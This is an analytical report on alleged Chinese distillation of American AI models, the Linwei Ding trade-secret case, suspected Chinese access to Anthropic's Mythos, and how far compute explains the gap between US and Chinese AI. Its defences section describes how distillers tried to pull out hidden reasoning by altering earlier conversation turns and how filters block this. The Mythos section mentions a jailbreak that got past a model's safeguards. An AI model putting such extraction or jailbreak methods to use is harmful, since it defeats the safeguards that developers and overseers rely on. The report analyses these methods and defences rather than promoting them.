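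On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than directing them. But CyberScoop reports that the agencies also judged from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

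Anthropic's own September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven companies. Five of them also appear in the government's advisory, while Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report and StepFun only in the advisory. Anthropic's counts have grown a great deal since February:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
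|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | none | no count | |

The periods differ too much for a ranking. DeepSeek had about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, more than three times Moonshot's daily average, although DeepSeek's total was lower.

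Anthropic says Alibaba used a standard prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the results. It also says Alibaba's researchers used Claude to help build the software they use to develop models. Z.ai mostly had Claude clean up reasoning it had already collected, and also used it to grade other models' outputs. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offers only American models.

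The oddest allegation is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. It says DeepSeek picked out users of certain coding tools, and that the forwarded material included passwords for a Russian government database. If this is true, anyone who tested a Moonshot or DeepSeek model through the company's own service may sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem, which is another reason to prefer them.

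### What the accusers saw and what they inferred

There is strong evidence that American models received large numbers of suspicious requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported similar behaviour on their own systems. The suspicious accounts sent near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill, while normal customers ask about many things. The three companies are competitors, so they are unlikely to have made this up together, though they have since agreed to share information about distillation and are no longer fully independent sources.

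Establishing who sent the requests is harder. In its February post, Anthropic says it used IP addresses, the data attached to each request, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It saw MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published plans. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and the evidence it describes suggests more than guesswork.

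The size of each company's campaign is less certain than its existence. Proxy services mix the traffic of many customers, and Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Any mistake in dividing this traffic would count exchanges under the wrong company.

Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba in its June letter and 151 million in its September count, so at least 122 million in the later total were not in the earlier one. If those all took place after 5 June, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may instead have attributed older traffic to Alibaba after the letter. Either way, the two totals overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

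An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges were answers to customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of them. Z.ai used most of its exchanges for cleaning. Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May, so that version couldn't have been trained on anything collected in June or July.

The evidence is weakest on what happened inside the Chinese companies. Anthropic states as fact that Claude's outputs went into particular Qwen models. It may know this because Alibaba's and SenseTime's engineers also used Claude to write their software, which would have shown Anthropic some of the code. But Anthropic has not published the account records behind its findings, and no outsider has checked its counts or its description of the training.

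The government's advisory adds some support, since intelligence agencies can see things a company can't. It lists which models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But the advisory isn't fully independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

All the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise those companies, close the loopholes through which they get American chips and make it easier for American developers to share information. Anthropic also cites distillation to defend export controls, arguing that people wrongly conclude from rapid Chinese progress that the controls have failed, when much of that progress came from American models. This gives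 Anthropic a reason to overstate how much Chinese developers depend on Claude.

The companies also have reasons to keep quiet about distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* observes that OpenAI's letter suggests its efforts to block distillation had not solved the problem. Investors are unlikely to welcome news that competitors can copy a company's main product by asking it questions. Overall, several leading Chinese developers very likely distilled American models without permission, but the exact numbers are much less reliable.

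### Why the traffic doesn't show the gain

CNAS tries to show that the campaigns were large enough to matter. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning. CNAS concludes that even a third of the captured tokens would exceed R1's dataset by orders of magnitude.

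A third would actually be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies did not take equal shares. If every exchange had the same average length, the estimate works out as follows:

| Company | Share of the exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
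| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |

The argument is therefore convincing for MiniMax, but DeepSeek's known total in February was smaller than the dataset it had used for R1 a year before. Anthropic's September figures are far larger. By the same method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to well over a trillion tokens. The government's advisory mentions only billions of tokens for all six companies, so either the government counted much less traffic or the exchanges with Alibaba were much shorter than Lambert assumed.

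Volume is also a poor measure of benefit. Wildeford and Bearman, who want Washington to sanction the companies involved, concede that the size of the gain is "unclear and disputed". Another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training, and training on them doesn't always improve the developer's model. Measuring the gain directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

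Test scores can't show whether Chinese models were trained on American ones, because the Chinese models' narrow strengths could come from distillation or, as CNAS also notes, from their developers' own priorities. The evidence about Z.ai is more specific. Anthropic says Z.ai collected hacking solutions from another American developer's best model before releasing GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI then ranked first among open-weight models in cyber. That timing suggests distillation may have helped, but Z.ai also built its own hacking exercises for training, and those could have improved the model without any copied answers.

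CNAS's best argument is that well-run companies in a very competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. It adds that Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has called on Chinese AI companies to break their "reliance on shortcuts". China's own training-data industry is immature, which would also make American outputs more valuable. This is good evidence that distillation helps. But Wildeford and Bearman argue that the campaigns went ahead because they cost so little compared with what they brought in. Companies will do something that cheap even for a modest gain.

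Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brings significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow so closely. This is the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. It doesn't settle how many months Chinese developers gain from distillation, which depends on what else they can use.

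### Silence, denial and a counter-charge

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter. Alibaba had not answered even the Global Times by the day after Anthropic's June accusation became public. Lawyers often advise silence, so it isn't an admission, but it means nobody has offered another explanation for the traffic. The Chinese embassy in Washington, however, called the White House memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

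Chinese commentators have gone further. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder" because it fears for America's technological dominance. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of distillation.

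Tian is right that distillation is common. American companies say so too, and Anthropic called it a legitimate method in its February post. But Anthropic's complaint is about false identities, evasion of bans and the use of Claude's outputs to build a competitor, and Tian doesn't address any of these in his defence. His point about motives is fair, since Anthropic does want rules that would hold back its rivals, but that doesn't make its accusation false.

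Other critics don't defend the Chinese companies but point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's $1.5 billion settlement over books it had used. Music Business Worldwide made the same comparison with song lyrics. Universal and other music publishers are suing Anthropic in two cases, one of which covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. BMG has brought a third case. Anthropic argues that its use of the lyrics was fair use, a defence in American copyright law.

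This objection makes it harder for Anthropic to claim the moral high ground. The two cases differ, since books don't come with a contract that bans training and novelists don't compete with Claude the way Qwen does, but an author whose sales suffer might not find these differences very persuasive. Still, the objection doesn't cast doubt on the facts. If Chinese models learned partly from Claude, their developers depended on Claude, even if Claude learned partly from books.

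### Breach of contract or theft?

The clearest legal wrong is a breach of contract. The American companies' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, and Toner says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all classed the campaigns as violations. A breach lets a company ban the account and perhaps sue, but neither remedy is much use against a customer in China who used a false name.

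It is legally unsettled whether distillation is theft. Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Wildeford and Bearman want to use an American law that punishes foreigners for stealing trade secrets, but they admit that applying it to model outputs would be a "novel interpretation". A company that sells answers to the public will have some difficulty arguing that those answers are secret. It has a better argument that its models' hidden reasoning is secret, because it tries to keep that from customers.

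Anthropic says that proxy services pay for accounts with stolen credit cards and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. That would be theft under any definition, but the proxy services may have done it without the Chinese developers' involvement.

Export controls don't cover querying a model over the internet, which "is not exporting the model", Kevin Wolf, who used to run export administration at the US Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026). A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify and punish those who use such queries to copy American models. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026. In an open letter about open-weight models, published by Microsoft, some American companies called for targeted measures against unlawful extraction but opposed sweeping restrictions on techniques that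 the whole industry uses. OpenAI backed the letter, according to TechRadar, five months after accusing DeepSeek.

"Theft" is therefore more a political description than a legal one, at least until a court or Congress decides otherwise. The word also blurs the difference between distillation and stealing model weights or internal documents, for which there is a different kind of evidence.

### The defences of autumn 2026

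American developers can do a good deal without new laws. Anthropic describes several measures:

- It tries to link suspicious accounts to a particular organisation, so that it can ban them together instead of one by one.
- Automatic filters look for requests that resemble distillation and block them.
- Claude gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version.
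- Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, stops new accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting at hidden reasoning.
- Anthropic can ask users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

Anthropic claims its defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI claims attempts to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. By that account, a distiller that used to need about two attempts for each piece of reasoning now needs more than a hundred. Either change would make distillation much more expensive.

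Both figures come from the companies that built the defences, and they can cover only the attempts those companies know about. The range in Anthropic's claim is also wide. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 90% of its data, it would keep 15 million exchanges, about as many as all three companies in the February post collected together. If it lost 99%, it would keep 1.5 million. OpenAI's figure covers hidden reasoning but not the answers that every customer can see, and workarounds may remain.

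There is some evidence that defences against copying have affected Chinese developers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards and moved to models it considered less protected. Reuters' source partly blamed better defences for the delay to GLM-5.5, and press reports describe difficulty at DeepSeek as well. But Z.ai's move also shows that one company's defences are of limited use when another's are easier to get past.

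American developers can't see all the traffic either. Many customers use Claude or GPT through cloud companies, and Amazon's cloud service promises not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. CNAS warns that if a campaign is spread over several such services, each company sees only a fragment of it. Toner points out that stricter filters would catch more distillers but also block more legitimate customers. A company that asks too many questions may also lose business to one that asks fewer.

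The defences also came late. Chinese developers keep the data they have already collected, and they can distil from each other's open-weight models without permission. But they lose access to the reasoning of the newest American models, so any effect of the defences should grow as those models improve and the old data become less useful.

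## Sorting proven theft from suspicion

Stealing an American model's weights would give a developer the model itself, whereas distillation involves training another model on the American model's answers. If China had secretly stolen weights, tests of published Chinese models would underestimate what China can do. Public debate often fails to distinguish distillation from weight theft. For example, in April 2026 a House committee held a hearing on China's campaign "to steal America's AI edge", and the senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, pressed witnesses about distillation, according to House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026).

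### What a thief could take

Stolen weights would give China a working model at once. The thief could run it, train it further, remove its safeguards and read the reasoning that its makers hide from customers, but would still need chips. American developers don't publish the size of their best models, but a model as large as Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, so holding a single copy would take about 20 of Huawei's 950DT chips. An intelligence agency could easily find that many, but serving millions of customers would take vastly more.

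Stolen weights also go out of date. The backward-looking gap would fall to zero on the day of the theft, but a thief who couldn't improve the model would be six months behind again six months later.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, such as training recipes, ways of preparing data and records of failed experiments. A thief would still have to train a model, but the secrets would save compute in every training run. Suppose American developers have seven times as much compute as Chinese ones and secret methods that get three times as much out of it. Their total advantage is 21-fold, and theft of the methods would cut it to sevenfold until they developed new ones. Some of these secrets are short enough to memorize, so their theft is harder to notice than the copying of several terabytes of data.

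Designs for chips and data centres take longer to become useful, because someone has to build the hardware. China's factories can't yet print the finest circuits, so the layout of an advanced American chip would be of limited use to them. Software that makes thousands of chips work together would be more useful for Huawei's large clusters.

### The public cases, from strongest evidence to weakest

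| Evidence | Case | What someone took, or may have taken | Connection with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved in court | Linwei Ding, former Google engineer | Chip and data-centre designs | He was starting a business there |
| Charged or sued over | xAI's suits against a former engineer and OpenAI | Algorithmic secrets | None claimed |
| Officially alleged | Distillation by Chinese developers | Model outputs | Officials name the companies |
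| Reported by unnamed sources | Intrusion at OpenAI in 2023 | Staff discussions of designs | None known |
| Reported by an unnamed source | Access to Anthropic's Mythos | Use of the model | An unidentified "China-linked group" |
| Conjectured | Spies inside American laboratories | Not specified | Assumed |

Apart from Ding's case, the best-known criminal charges about China and AI concern smuggled chips.

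### What Linwei Ding took, and what the court decided

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, and from May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal account. News reports give different totals because the case grew. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, prosecutors cited more than 500 files, a later indictment alleged more than 1,000, and the evidence covered more than 2,000 pages.

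The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. None of the reports mentions model weights.

While still at Google, Ding became involved with Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document saying that the company had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

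In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

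On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He ruled that the evidence was too weak to show that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did apply to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard, but he applied in late 2023, after that period.

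Ding's trade-secret convictions remain. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

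Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). They are a government decision and don't reinstate the espionage verdict.

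The case proves that an employee took valuable hardware secrets and tried to build a Chinese business on them, but not that Beijing directed him or that any leading Chinese developer benefited. Neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan makes one of China's best-known models.

### A break-in at OpenAI and a quarrel between American companies

In July 2024 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed people, that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because its executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

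The break-in is poor evidence of Chinese theft, since nobody has publicly linked the hacker to China. It is better evidence about how such incidents are disclosed, since the public learned of it more than a year later, and only because people talked to a newspaper.

Departing employees may also take secrets with them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, claiming that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models before moving to OpenAI. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. A judge dismissed xAI's first complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. The alleged recipient is American, so the dispute shows only that American laboratories fear losing secrets in this way.

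### Did a Chinese group use Mythos?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

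The next day Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, on the news site Semafor, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He cited one unnamed person. He wrote that it was unclear which organisation had used the model, how it had got access and how the White House had found out. Anthropic told him that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their discussions of the order.

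Others added to the claim when they repeated it. Fortune (2026) attributed it to several unnamed sources. It also wrote that the group was suspected of using a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had discovered, though it said the evidence for this suspicion was unclear. Albergotti's article mentions the jailbreak but doesn't say that the Chinese group used it.

Other accounts of the order focus on the jailbreak. David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern and that the company believed the reason was a jailbreak.

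Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak revealed, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. If so, a Chinese group would have gained little from this jailbreak that it couldn't get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so it had a reason to play down the problem.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The quoted statement doesn't mention China.

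The suspicion could still be right, since governments often have reasons to keep such evidence secret. A group with unauthorised access but no copy of the weights could use the model to look for software flaws or collect answers for distillation, but only until Anthropic cut off its access. Albergotti didn't report that anyone had stolen weights. He also wrote that Mythos launched in April, so the suspected access may have been to the earlier Mythos Preview.

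### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no court, government or developer had publicly confirmed that China had stolen the weights of an American frontier model, though some official language suggests that it had. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a House investigation found DeepSeek's staff had "infiltrated" American models and violated companies' terms of service. These claims, which China's embassy called "groundless", describe misuse of a service, not possession of its weights.

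In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee said that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". That again points to distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers the September warning from three US agencies, which also points to distillation. The committee's report has a classified annex, so officials may know of cases they haven't made public.

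Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The leak came from a large group of users and was not a Chinese operation against a closely guarded model.

### Why some people think theft is likely anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American laboratories were developing the key methods for human-level AI with security far too weak to keep them from China. He was at first more worried about the theft of algorithmic secrets than of model weights, because he thought the secrets could be as useful as having a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He expected the weights to matter most later, once models could do AI research themselves.

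Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board about Chinese theft after the 2023 break-in, and OpenAI later dismissed him. He says the warning contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denies that it did.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND gave laboratories a way to measure their security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They define five levels by the strongest attackers that each should stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
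|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A laboratory at SL3 could be safe from most criminals and still lose its weights to a Chinese agency. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work, with help from governments.

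In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China steals the weights of a model that the leading American company uses to speed up its own research. The theft, set in early 2027, speeds up Chinese research too, but China stays behind because it has fewer chips. The scenario shows how weights could be worth more than one finished product. It isn't evidence that such a theft will happen, since its authors chose the events.

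The argument that theft is likely depends on four premises: China wants American secrets, it can get them, the laboratories' defences are too weak to stop it, and the victims might not know.

There is good evidence of demand in China for American AI technology. Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to get American chips and model outputs, and Ding expected to find investors for a copy of Google's platform. But we can't tell from this how much Beijing wants model weights in particular, since a country short of chips may prefer methods that save compute.

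China can almost certainly hack well-defended organisations. American officials have blamed its state hackers for breaking into telephone companies and for taking the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a government agency. But these break-ins don't prove that China can copy a frontier model unnoticed, since a laboratory can guard one set of files much more closely than an agency can guard records that many of its staff use.

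Outsiders know much less about the companies' defences. In April 2026 Senator Banks's office (2026) released letters asking nine technology companies whether they could prevent Chinese theft of their models, how they handled insider threats and whether they would tell the government about security threats. The office cited "mounting evidence" that China was using state-backed programmes, corporate infiltration and coercion to obtain AI technology.

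Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, says such labs do little vetting. In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he says he is 90% confident that Chinese spies are already inside both companies. His experience lends weight to what he says about vetting. But NDTV reports no evidence for the 90% figure, and working at a company doesn't by itself reveal which colleagues are spies.

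Ding's case supports the premise that defences are weak, since he copied files for almost a year at Google, one of the world's most experienced technology companies. But the case is several years old, and laboratories may guard model weights more closely than Google guarded those files.

The fourth premise is reasonable but makes the argument hard to test, because a complete lack of confirmed thefts then fits it too. How much this silence should reassure us depends on how often a theft would become public. If q is someone's initial estimate that China has stolen frontier weights, and d is the chance that such a theft would be public by now, the estimate after hearing nothing should be:

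p = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a theft happened. If a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, the lack of public reports should lower that estimate to about 17%. If the chance of it becoming public were only 30%, the estimate would fall to about 41%. The 2023 break-in suggests that this chance may be low, so the lack of reports is weak evidence against theft. It isn't evidence for theft, and the initial estimate has to come from the other premises.

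Together, these premises make it very likely that China has tried to get American laboratories' secrets, and plausible that it has some of them. They don't justify confidence that it has the weights of frontier models.

### Chinese models don't look like stolen copies

Many ideas reach China without theft. American researchers publish papers, employees move between companies, and researchers who return to China remember what worked. American law can forbid these researchers to take documents or reveal trade secrets, but it can't stop them from using their general skills. When a Chinese laboratory adopts a method soon after an American laboratory does, spying is only one of several explanations.

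The Chinese models also lag too far behind American ones to be recent copies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months, and a developer with current American weights could have done better. Kimi K3, for example, was far behind the leading American models at hacking. Most of its attention layers also use Moonshot's own published method.

American laboratories can check for copying more directly, because they have their own weights and can download those of most leading Chinese models. They would probably recognise a lightly altered copy of their own model, and none has announced finding one.

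This evidence rules out the crudest use of stolen weights but not every theft. A government could keep a stolen model for its own hackers, and a company could use one privately to produce training data for a new model, which would resemble one trained by distillation. But the more secretly China used stolen weights, the less they would help explain the quality of its published models.

### What suspicion costs

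The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its newest models, whether or not they were suspected of anything. Similar rules across the industry would badly hurt American laboratories, which employ many researchers from China. Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry. If such restrictions drove researchers back to China, those researchers would legally take their knowledge with them.

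In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against university scientists. Several of those cases collapsed, and many researchers of Chinese descent said they felt like suspects. The department ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias.

Stricter vetting also wouldn't necessarily have stopped Ding. He joined Google three years before he began copying files, and the Chinese ventures in the case all date from after he was hired. Limits on who can copy sensitive files, and alarms when someone copies many of them, would have been more likely to stop him. Nevo and colleagues recommend reducing the number of people with access to weights, which a laboratory can do without considering where employees were born.

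## Explaining why the gap is smaller than the chip counts suggest

According to the most quoted estimate, American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put Chinese models about 13 months behind. Most measurements show a gap of six to eight months, and some show a smaller one. Stolen weights probably don't explain the difference. Either Chinese developers get much more out of each chip than the estimate assumes, or the estimate is wrong.

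### From chips to months

The estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, the think tank that opposed the H200 sales. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the institute first estimated from past growth in capabilities with compute that America's compute should give it a 13-month lead. It then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

The conversion depends on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how much a developer's methods get out of it. A Chinese developer with American methods and a sixteenth of the compute should be where American developers were when their own effective compute was a sixteenth of today's. If R is the American advantage and d is the number of months effective compute takes to double, then:

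lag = log₂(R) × d

Sixteen is four doublings, so a lag of 13 months implies one doubling every 3.25 months, or growth of about 13 times a year. That rate is reasonable because the compute used in the largest training runs has historically grown four to five times a year, and Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed for pre-training about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 15 times a year.

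By the same rule, 6.5 months is two doublings, so distillation would be worth four times as many chips, which is the comparison 80,000 Hours makes. The answer changes a lot with the inputs, even if we keep the measured gap at 6.5 months:

| American advantage | Months per doubling | Expected lag in months | Months left to explain | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 3.25 | 13 | 6.5 | 4 times |
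| 8 times | 3.25 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 2 times |
| 5 times | 3.25 | 7.5 | 1 | 1.25 times |
| 16 times | 5 | 20 | 13.5 | 6.5 times |
| 8 times | 5 | 15 | 8.5 | 3.2 times |

A doubling time of five months is hard to defend, because it means growth of only 5.3 times a year, little more than the growth in training compute alone. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is more doubtful. The American advantage is about six to eight times when the count covers all the chips that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones. Just Security, an American online journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 estimating that the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five. At that ratio, the gap is almost as large as the chip counts suggest.

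Sources differ on what the figure of 16 measures. ChinaTalk describes it as the ratio of compute available to the top laboratories on each side, including compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, applies it to training compute. These three ratios could easily differ by a factor of two, which is enough to change the expected lag by more than three months.

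### Is 13 to 14 months behind a measurement?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following. It adds the average measured gap of seven months to the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation. The result is consistent with the 13 months derived from compute, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because it relies on the institute's 6.5 months.

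If the true gap is larger than the measured one, one calculation makes Chinese developers look more dependent on American models and the other makes them look less dependent. ChinaTalk estimates that American laboratories' lead is about two months longer than it appears because they hold back models, which would make the gap nine months. Adding the 6.5 months attributed to distillation would put Chinese developers 15.5 months behind without it. But if compute alone would put them 13 months behind, a nine-month gap means distillation has recovered only four months.

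Subtraction alone can't show how much distillation contributes, because it would credit distillation with everything else the formula leaves out. The Institute for Progress therefore calibrated its estimate on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk calls such evidence useful but scarce, and says other estimates are similar on average but vary a good deal. The institute wants Washington to tighten chip controls and help companies counter distillation, and its estimate supports both policies.

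Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar proportion, starting from a smaller gap. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a reprint from The Economist, puts Chinese models three to six months behind. It reports Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. That would make it about six to 12 months.

### What the R1 experiments measured

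DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 training examples and trained several smaller models on them, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. These are the results for R1 and three of its students, with sizes in billions of parameters used per token:

| Model | Size | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
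| Qwen student | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on the mathematics test but less than half of its score on graduate-level science. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses such results to estimate how much distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed, and finds a several-fold reduction on the science test and more than a hundredfold on the mathematics test. Any estimate calibrated on R1 therefore depends on the test chosen, and that choice can change the estimate by more than the whole gap between America and China.

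Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found little. Olmo 3, the open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it explains at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do much worse on some other tests, especially those requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

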